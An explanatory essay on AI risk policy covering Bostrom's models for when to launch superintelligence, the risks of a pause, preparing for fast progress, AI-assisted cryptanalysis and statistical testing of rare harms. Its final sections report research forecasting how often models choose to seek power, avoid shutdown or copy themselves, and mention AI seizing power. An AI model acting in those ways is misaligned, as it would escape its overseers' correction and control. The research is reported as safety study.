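Discounting the future at 3% a year makes most of the 1,400 years count for very little, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. If safety research makes no progress, the break-even risk for launching now falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, so waiting means giving up more. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

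Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, which suggests that extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. He represents this with a standard formula from economics and sets the degree of risk aversion using research on how people value length of life. With a starting risk of 50%, the best waits are as follows.

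| Yearly fall in risk | Simple model | With 3% discounting | Also with life twice as good | Also with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The changes hardly affect the answer when safety research is fast, but when it is slow they affect it so much that the model is close to useless as a guide. Moving the discount rate from zero to 3%, both reasonable choices, changes the answer from launching today to waiting a generation. A risk-averse planner also accepts more danger than the term suggests. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the risk-averse planner in the last column still launches with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

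The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom adds that poor people have less to lose and more to gain. He therefore argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner. His argument assumes that those members would share in the benefits, which several commenters doubted.

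### Before and after AGI exists

The models so far assume that someone could launch AGI today and that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more detailed version with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause before its release.

He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with safety research. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, so progress then slows. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

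If the starting risk in that scenario is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The risk has fallen only to about 26% by then, so the technology is still extremely dangerous, but the pause ends because research has slowed. The best pause is 6.3 years if the starting risk is 80% and less than four months if it is 5%.

Bostrom also lets the planner speed up Phase 1. Suppose AGI would normally take five years to arrive, safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, and the starting risk is 50%. The best plan is to build AGI immediately if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He largely agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord about when safety research is most productive, but they want to slow the approach to superintelligence, whereas he would often hurry towards AGI to reach that period sooner.

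Hurrying makes sense only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months, so a company acting alone could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its place. Hurrying and then pausing also requires the finished system to be safe to study, and Christiano warns that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be too capable for people to control. Bostrom's model does not separately represent courts, regulators or public understanding, which could all be worse prepared if AGI arrived five years early. He does build another version, in which safety test results guide the decision to launch.

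### What the calculation leaves out

The strongest criticism is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, so the only loss he attributes to extinction is their deaths. In a 2003 paper he had shown that when future generations count too, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), accuses him of arguing for haste while leaving himself room to disown the conclusion. Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

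In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not claim the paper's moral view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving everybody who might ever live. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the calculation cannot settle when a society should launch, as Bostrom says in the paper.

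To test how much the omission matters, another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who consider only themselves would wait eight months and expect to live 1,120 years. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and expect to live 1,008. In every case in Bostrom's first table of waiting times, the sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years.

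The same commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could, more generally, be the expected fraction of humanity that dies. If so, his simplest model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but the commenter argued that the first is worse because the second leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

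Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. Both replies are reasonable, but neither fixes how the model treats extinction. A disaster that killed 97% of humanity would leave about 250 million people, who might learn from it. An average of life-years leaves out that chance, so it cannot distinguish an unrecoverable failure from a terrible one that people survive. The surgery comparison has the same fault, since other people survive when a patient dies on the operating table.

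Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want things other than years of life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed but doubted that these wishes would change the timing much. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had put off. That wish is probably the most important of the three. It is unclear how strongly most people hold it, because a survey by Schubert and colleagues, cited by a defender of Bostrom, found that people asked in the plainest way did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

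### Counting humanity's survival instead

The best time to launch a superintelligence depends heavily on the goal. In a model Binder published in 2021, the planner cares only about the chance that humanity survives and reaches a good future. The model assumes that humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. An aligned superintelligence would end that risk, while a misaligned one would cause extinction. The planner should launch when the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of alignment equals the yearly risk from other causes.

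If b is the background risk of human extinction and the danger from AI shrinks at rate k, the acceptable risk at launch is b/(b + k). Bostrom's formula is almost the same, but uses individual deaths instead of extinction. Binder's illustrative background risk is 0.1% a year. With k at 0.1, the acceptable risk is about 1%, compared with Bostrom's 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about 39 years, compared with his 9.5. Two people who agree on every technical fact about AI could therefore disagree by about three decades on how long to wait, depending on whether they count individual lives or the survival of the species.

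Binder's model does not support waiting forever. If the background risk never falls to zero, humanity would eventually die out without superintelligence, so at some point even a dangerous launch is better than none. The model also implies that partial preparation can bring a dangerous launch forward, if it reassures the people who are most eager to proceed. A government that fears its own destruction has a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If it put that risk at 1% a year, it would accept a launch risk of about 9%. If a new safety technique then cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch, although humanity would have done better to wait.

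### How a pause could backfire

All these models assume that somebody controls the date. In practice, people must demand, negotiate and enforce a pause, and Bostrom lists many ways this could do harm.

Some risks of pushing for a pause are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may lose credibility. Campaigns could radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against outside pressure and sideline safety researchers. They might also lead to badly designed regulation that slows useful products without addressing the main dangers.

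A pause could also push development into secrecy or into less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it from civilian companies to the military. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between pausing and racing for two rival states. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they are more afraid of the other getting ahead, both race even though they know the race will probably end in ruin. Better understanding of the danger could therefore make a pause easier to sustain, which is a reason to study the danger before trying to negotiate a pause.

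Strict enforcement of a pause would reduce cheating, but Bostrom fears that the machinery for it could push the world towards totalitarian control. A pause might also cause a recession, and it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped reduce.

Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, even if companies train no new models. AI could then leap forward when the pause ends, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the problem more formally. If computing power keeps growing, a laboratory has more of it after a delay. The easiest way to value a delay is therefore wrong to assume that the laboratory will resume exactly the path it would otherwise have followed. Growing computing power also makes an agreement to pause harder to maintain. In the model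 in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a developer that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only about six after two years of full compliance. Inspectors would then have about half as long to notice a violation.

Finally, a temporary halt might become permanent. Bostrom worries that each generation of decision-makers could find reasons to postpone the launch a little longer. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that a pause would destroy, and that investors might not return. This is speculative, and someone who thinks the starting risk is very high might welcome a permanent halt.

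A commenter objected that many items on Bostrom's list describe pauses that fail, and so don't count against a pause that works. That is true, but a government can't guarantee that a pause will work, so it has to consider how an attempt might go. Bostrom acknowledges that even a failed attempt could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

The dangers of a pause also depend on who stops. If a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, no new enforcement is needed, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but there is more risk that it would create bureaucracy, exempt the military or become permanent. A worldwide ban with good verification could prevent work from moving elsewhere, though it would be the hardest to lift. Bostrom also suggests a more modest pause for a close race between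 the United States and China. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

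## What can be prepared before the technology arrives?

Much of the work that a pause would make time for could begin without one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of it must, because once AI can replace human researchers, other new technologies will follow so quickly that it will be too late to start preparing for them. Their argument depends on the prediction that a century's progress will happen in a decade.

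### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the total amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends as they stood in early 2025. The computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

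Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI has matched human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

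Experiments would slow progress, since a drug trial takes time however clever its designers are. To allow for this, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But the allowance is a guess, and in a field that can advance only through more experiments, no amount of extra reasoning would help much. They reply that AI could reuse old data, run simulations and design far better experiments. They also note that their prediction is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply most of the century's worth of progress while particle physics barely advanced. This makes the prediction easier to defend but less alarming, because most people would notice a century's progress in mathematics much less than the same progress in medicine.

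Other critics doubt that inventions would change society so quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend their earlier essay comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology and are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. If so, laboratories would produce inventions faster than hospitals or schools could adopt them.

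MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people and institutions would not speed up much, and this worries them. They imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Slow adoption protects a society from technologies that do harm only when millions of people use them, but not from a new weapon, which one government can use as soon as it works.

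### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if the way people handle it could greatly change the value of present and future lives. Their examples include AI systems or small groups of people seizing power, swarms of tiny armed drones, and a rush to claim resources in space. Other examples are whether some AI systems deserve legal rights, and opportunities a society could waste, such as enough wealth for everyone to live well.

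One argument is that a society only needs to make superintelligence safe in advance, and can then ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some kinds of work. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and they expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough for AI to help people manage it.

Some challenges will come before AI can help with them. A president or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country. A later superintelligence could not be relied on to restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized the country would control the superintelligence too. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before any AI could help deal with them. This reasoning is sound if the abilities arrive in that order, but the order is a forecast.

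The chance to influence other challenges comes before the challenges themselves. Treaties take years to negotiate, and because politicians serve fixed terms, the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning control of all the world's resources. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% share, which is the same size on average, because the first fifth of the resources is worth more to them than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, for example, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. But once a country knows it has won, sharing would mean giving up most of its winnings for nothing in return.

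Rivals might sign such an agreement early for that reason, but the winner might not keep it, because the incentive that would stop a winner from signing would also tempt it to cheat. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible is very hard, and they hope AI will help. Their proposal to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries seems more likely to last, because a would-be winner would find it harder to undo than a promise.

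Collingridge's dilemma applies to early agreements too. Negotiators who write rules today for mining asteroids know very little about the industry, and their rules could last for decades, as the last major space agreement has for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry elsewhere in the paper about one generation locking in its values, which a badly written treaty could do. They partly avoid the problem by suggesting rules that expire, or that take effect only after a set event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

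They would also like people to agree in advance on a sign that the period of very fast progress has begun, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. A fixed sign would make it harder for a society to accept each small step without noticing how much had changed.

Some of their other proposals depend much less on forecasts. When they wrote, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models. Changing the procurement rules and training staff would be useful even if AI progress stalled, and both take long enough that a government should start before a crisis.

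### Preparing to recover

Wildavsky would have distrusted much of that list. In *Searching for Safety*, he attacked the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it is harmless. He thought danger and safety usually come from the same activities. Jogging, for example, briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but lowers it over a lifetime, so banning it to prevent heart attacks during exercise would cause more heart attacks overall. A society that bans a risky technology loses any protection the technology would have provided and anything people would have learned from using it.

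His second objection was that money spent on a danger that never arrives is not available for one that does. Where dangers are unknown, he preferred to build up wealth, knowledge and other resources that people can use for almost any purpose. He favoured anticipation only where people could reliably predict a danger and knew how to prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in their original essay. They recommend policies that would help in many possible futures, because experts disagree deeply about what AI will do, and they make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. They would rather strengthen defences outside the AI system than restrict powerful models to a few companies, which they warn would create single points of failure. If one company's model refuses to write fraudulent emails, a criminal can find another model, but a good email filter works regardless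 of who wrote the message.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controlling what AI can do gets harder as more developers catch up, so it looks for later points at which people could interrupt the harm. For example, criminal penalties might discourage someone from using AI to attack a hospital's computers, and more secure software might defeat the attack. If both fail, backups and paper records would let doctors keep treating patients. The main attraction of resilience is that it doesn't depend on the cause of the disruption, so the backups would be just as useful after a flood.

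Resilience also has limits. A hospital can recover from an attack by sending patients to its neighbours, but not if every hospital in the region runs the same software and fails on the same day. MacAskill and Moorhouse think ordinary trial and error would be too slow if a century's technology arrived in a decade. After a seizure of power, the people who would normally correct mistakes might no longer be able to. Stocking up for emergencies still requires some foresight, because masks help against an airborne disease but not a waterborne one.

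Anticipation fails when people prepare for the wrong danger or choose the wrong remedy. It can also fail when they misjudge when the danger will arrive. A government that expects a danger in 2050 may sensibly spend its money on other things first, and be unprepared if the danger arrives in 2030.

### How far ahead can people see?

AI forecasts have often been wrong about timing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

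| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
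| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | The median AI researcher expected about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters expected none yet | None yet |

The errors about AI's abilities were nearly all underestimates, so a government that relied on the typical expert would have prepared too late. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

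This does not show that governments should simply believe company leaders, because Todd examined a period of unusually fast progress, which favours whoever made the boldest predictions. The ranking could reverse if progress slowed. Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his forecasts improved.

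Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects better than its abilities, which grew much faster than expected while the effects on GDP and jobs stayed small. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, though the effects could still arrive later. For someone deciding what to prepare, an exact date matters less than the consequences of getting it wrong. Training civil servants ten years too early wastes a little money, but starting a ten-year project five years too late could be disastrous.

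### Encryption against a machine nobody has built

Cryptographers have had to prepare for a danger with no known date. Secure websites rely on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message but only the holder of a secret key can unlock it. One common system, RSA, is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to split a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could do this quickly.

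The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, organised a public search for post-quantum cryptography, which would replace existing methods and resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a web page that the agency still updates, lists six standardisation conferences between April 2018 and September 2025. NIST published its first main standards in 2024, including ML-KEM, which two computers can use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

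Cryptographers had to prepare before quantum computers could break encryption, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. In an interview with AIwire (2024), a NIST expert cited estimates that a quantum computer able to break the encryption was 10 to 15 years away, but stressed that nobody knew. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for codebreaking and communications security, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

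The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple rule. Suppose that records must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption will take y years, and a capable quantum computer is z years away. If

x + y > z,

some records will be exposed. For example, let x be 10, y be 8 and z be 15. A record encrypted with the old method just before the replacement is finished, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but the quantum computer arrives in year 15. Resilience cannot help here, because no later upgrade protects a message that somebody has already copied.

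#### Testing by public attack

NIST had no large quantum computer on which to test its candidates for quantum-resistant cryptography, so it published their designs and invited experts to break them. The experts could run attacks on ordinary computers or work out mathematically what a quantum computer could do. Breaking a candidate at this stage harms nobody, because nobody depends on it yet. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's process.

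AI is now used in these attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that roughly 60 hours of work by the model cut the number of steps needed to recover a key from HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. But according to CyberScoop, keys would have to double in size to regain their old strength, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had to change any software, since HAWK was still a candidate.

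Public attack tests a design only against people who publish what they find. An intelligence agency that had broken a standard might keep quiet about it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says only people with access to classified information can know what the NSA has already discovered. Public attack can also take years to expose a flaw, and SIKE survived for years before two researchers found how to break it. A scheme that has survived years of public attack still deserves more trust than a new one, but nobody can say exactly how much more.

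#### The lattice results

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on it being extremely hard to find certain points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys small and computation fast, the standards use "module" lattices, which are built from blocks with a repeating algebraic structure that attackers can try to exploit.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some module-lattice problems, which an unreleased model had found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Anthropic had shared the results with several CIRG members two weeks earlier. The assessment concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far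 more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks are also impractical, but they require much less computation.

The result matters because it means larger blocks would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. Let n be the size of each block. If an attack takes roughly 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 squares the work. If it takes roughly n raised to the power log₂ n, the same change raises the work only from 2^64 steps to 2^81. The work for the new attack grows in this slower way, but its real formula has much larger numbers in the exponent, so the attack still takes a very large number of steps at the block sizes people use. The current standards get extra security by adding more blocks and keeping n at 256, so the discovery does not directly provide an attack on them.

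CIRG expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. Three days later, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to speed up the move.

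CIRG's other recommendations combine anticipation with resilience. It advises users to combine two schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and to design systems in which they can quickly replace a broken scheme. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones. NIST has already selected one that does not use lattices, HQC, for standardisation.

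Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on lattices without the repeating structure, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. But a failed attack is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the attacker tried. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

#### The wrong danger, the right preparation

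Days later, a different problem showed how useful the preparation had been. On 2 December, three American government bodies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that both had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

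Cryptographers had designed those standards to resist quantum computers, and few of them had expected AI to find such weaknesses so soon. In February 2023, someone on NIST's discussion forum raised a hypothetical scenario about cryptography after AI. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, replied that ChatGPT was "somewhat underwhelming" at chess, though he acknowledged that cryptographers had misjudged the difficulty of breaking codes before. Their replacement for today's encryption was also useful against a threat they had mostly not foreseen. This was partly luck, because AI might have found the serious weakness in lattices instead.

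Publishing a standard is also much easier than getting everybody to use it. More than two years after NIST published ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished moving their systems. They had planned to take several more years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Governments also had no clear way to tell the public about the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the danger was, while the price of bitcoin plunged.

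Soghoian fears that panic will now make organisations change their encryption too quickly. He compares the task to fixing the Y2K bug, which threatened computers at the start of 2000, but without the years of planning and testing that came before that deadline. A rushed change costs more and can take important systems offline, so organisations that put off the work may now cause some of the disruption themselves.

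## Which risks can be tested before release, and which appear only at scale?

Cryptographers could test ML-KEM before anyone relied on it because a flaw in an encryption method exists from the start, however many people use it. Many other harms go undetected in testing because they are rare, build up slowly, come from many users affecting one another, or arise when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Of these, only the harms missed because they are rare can be caught simply by making the same test larger.

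### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose a company gives a new product to n people and none of them comes to harm. If the product harms each user with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

when p is small. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is the value of p at which only 5% of trials would come out clean. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is

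p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 people use a product in a trial without harm, the company can say with 95% confidence that the product harms no more than 1 user in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't show whether it is.

Suppose a product harms 1 user in 100,000. A trial of 3,000 people would produce 0.03 cases on average and would have about a 97% chance (e^(−0.03)) of producing none. If 10 million people buy the product, it will harm about 100 of them.

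| People in a clean trial | Highest rate it leaves open | Cases at that rate among 10 million users | Chance of missing a harm that strikes 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99.7% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5% |

Drug companies typically test a new medicine on a few thousand people before a regulator approves it, so their trials usually fall near the second row of the table. Regulators accept trials of this size because a trial of 300,000 people would be very expensive and would delay a useful drug for years. They rely on monitoring after approval to find what the trials missed. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and researchers look for patterns in health records.

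RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, had a rare side effect that its trials were too small to establish. In those trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants, a difference that could easily have been chance. The vaccine went on sale in the United States in 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported enough cases soon after vaccination to cause concern, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Later estimates put the risk at around 1 in 10,000. Before two replacement vaccines went on sale, their makers tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 infants.

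Monitoring caught the problem with RotaShield partly because the bowel condition was unusual and appeared within days. It is much worse at catching a small increase in a common illness. Suppose a drug raises the chance of a heart attack during the trial period from 1% to 1.2%. In a trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, researchers would expect 18 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, too small a difference to support a conclusion. By a standard calculation, they would need about 43,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among 10 million users, the drug would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks, 200 times as many cases as a harm that affects 1 in 100,000. But a doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the drug. Health records might eventually reveal the increase, but people who take a drug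 differ from people who do not, a problem Levitt avoided with his coin toss.

The rule of three therefore gives a best-case estimate, because it assumes that somebody would recognise the harm, that the harm never happens without the product, and that the people in the trial resemble later users.

### Miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would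 take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

No company was close to this at the time. Paddock told Fortune (2016) that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles over several years, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths on average over 10 million miles, so a driverless fleet with the same death rate would have about a 90% chance of driving that far without causing any.

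If one person dies during the test, the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If engineers rewrite the software halfway through, the earlier miles were driven with software that is no longer in use.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported for every 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without one. The same 100 cars could cover that distance in about two months. A developer might use injuries as a guide to deaths, but only if driverless cars crash in the way people do. A car that avoids nearly every minor collision but occasionally fails to detect a lorry would have an excellent injury record despite the risk of fatal crashes.

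RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many of the cars are on the road. Kalra and Paddock wanted the industry to develop other ways to test safety. Companies have since put driverless taxis into service, which means many of the miles used to measure safety are now driven with passengers aboard and other people on the road.

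### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Software is easier to test before release than drugs or cars in one respect, because a developer can run an AI model thousands of times on the same input without harming anybody. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use repeated runs to predict failures too rare to show up in a small test. They note that a safety test typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day.

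An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a bad answer. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same dangerous request might get 999 refusals and then one harmful reply. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a bad answer its "elicitation probability". Two queries that the model refused during a test could have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, but their test results would be the same.

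Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues study how those grow as the number of queries increases. Let p be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and find that the score rises roughly in a straight line as log n increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test, and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record of river levels.

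To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The average absolute errors were still below two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. Accuracy improved with larger tests. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the results of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten.

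A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the same test's pass-or-fail results would have given no forecast. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than concentrating on the extremes.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled hundreds of full answers to some queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

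Jones and colleagues also predicted whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the standing instructions a business had given it. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by about five percentage points on average. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently with real tools.

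The total risk of a harmful answer can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be 1 − e^(−5), or more than 99%.

The largest jump in Jones and colleagues' experiments was a factor of a thousand, whereas going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. They expect the trend to hold at that scale, but checking would mean generating up to billions of queries, which they could not afford. Their forecasts also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as during the test, but attackers try something else when a request fails, and ordinary users find new purposes for a model. Finally, the developer has to know which behaviour to look for, so the method cannot forecast a harm that nobody has thought to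 define.

### A small share of a very large number

In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of severe distress. The shares are small, but they represent many people because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI Sharpens Its Safety Rules As Users Lean Emotionally On ChatGPT* (2025), a blog post from the same week.

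| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

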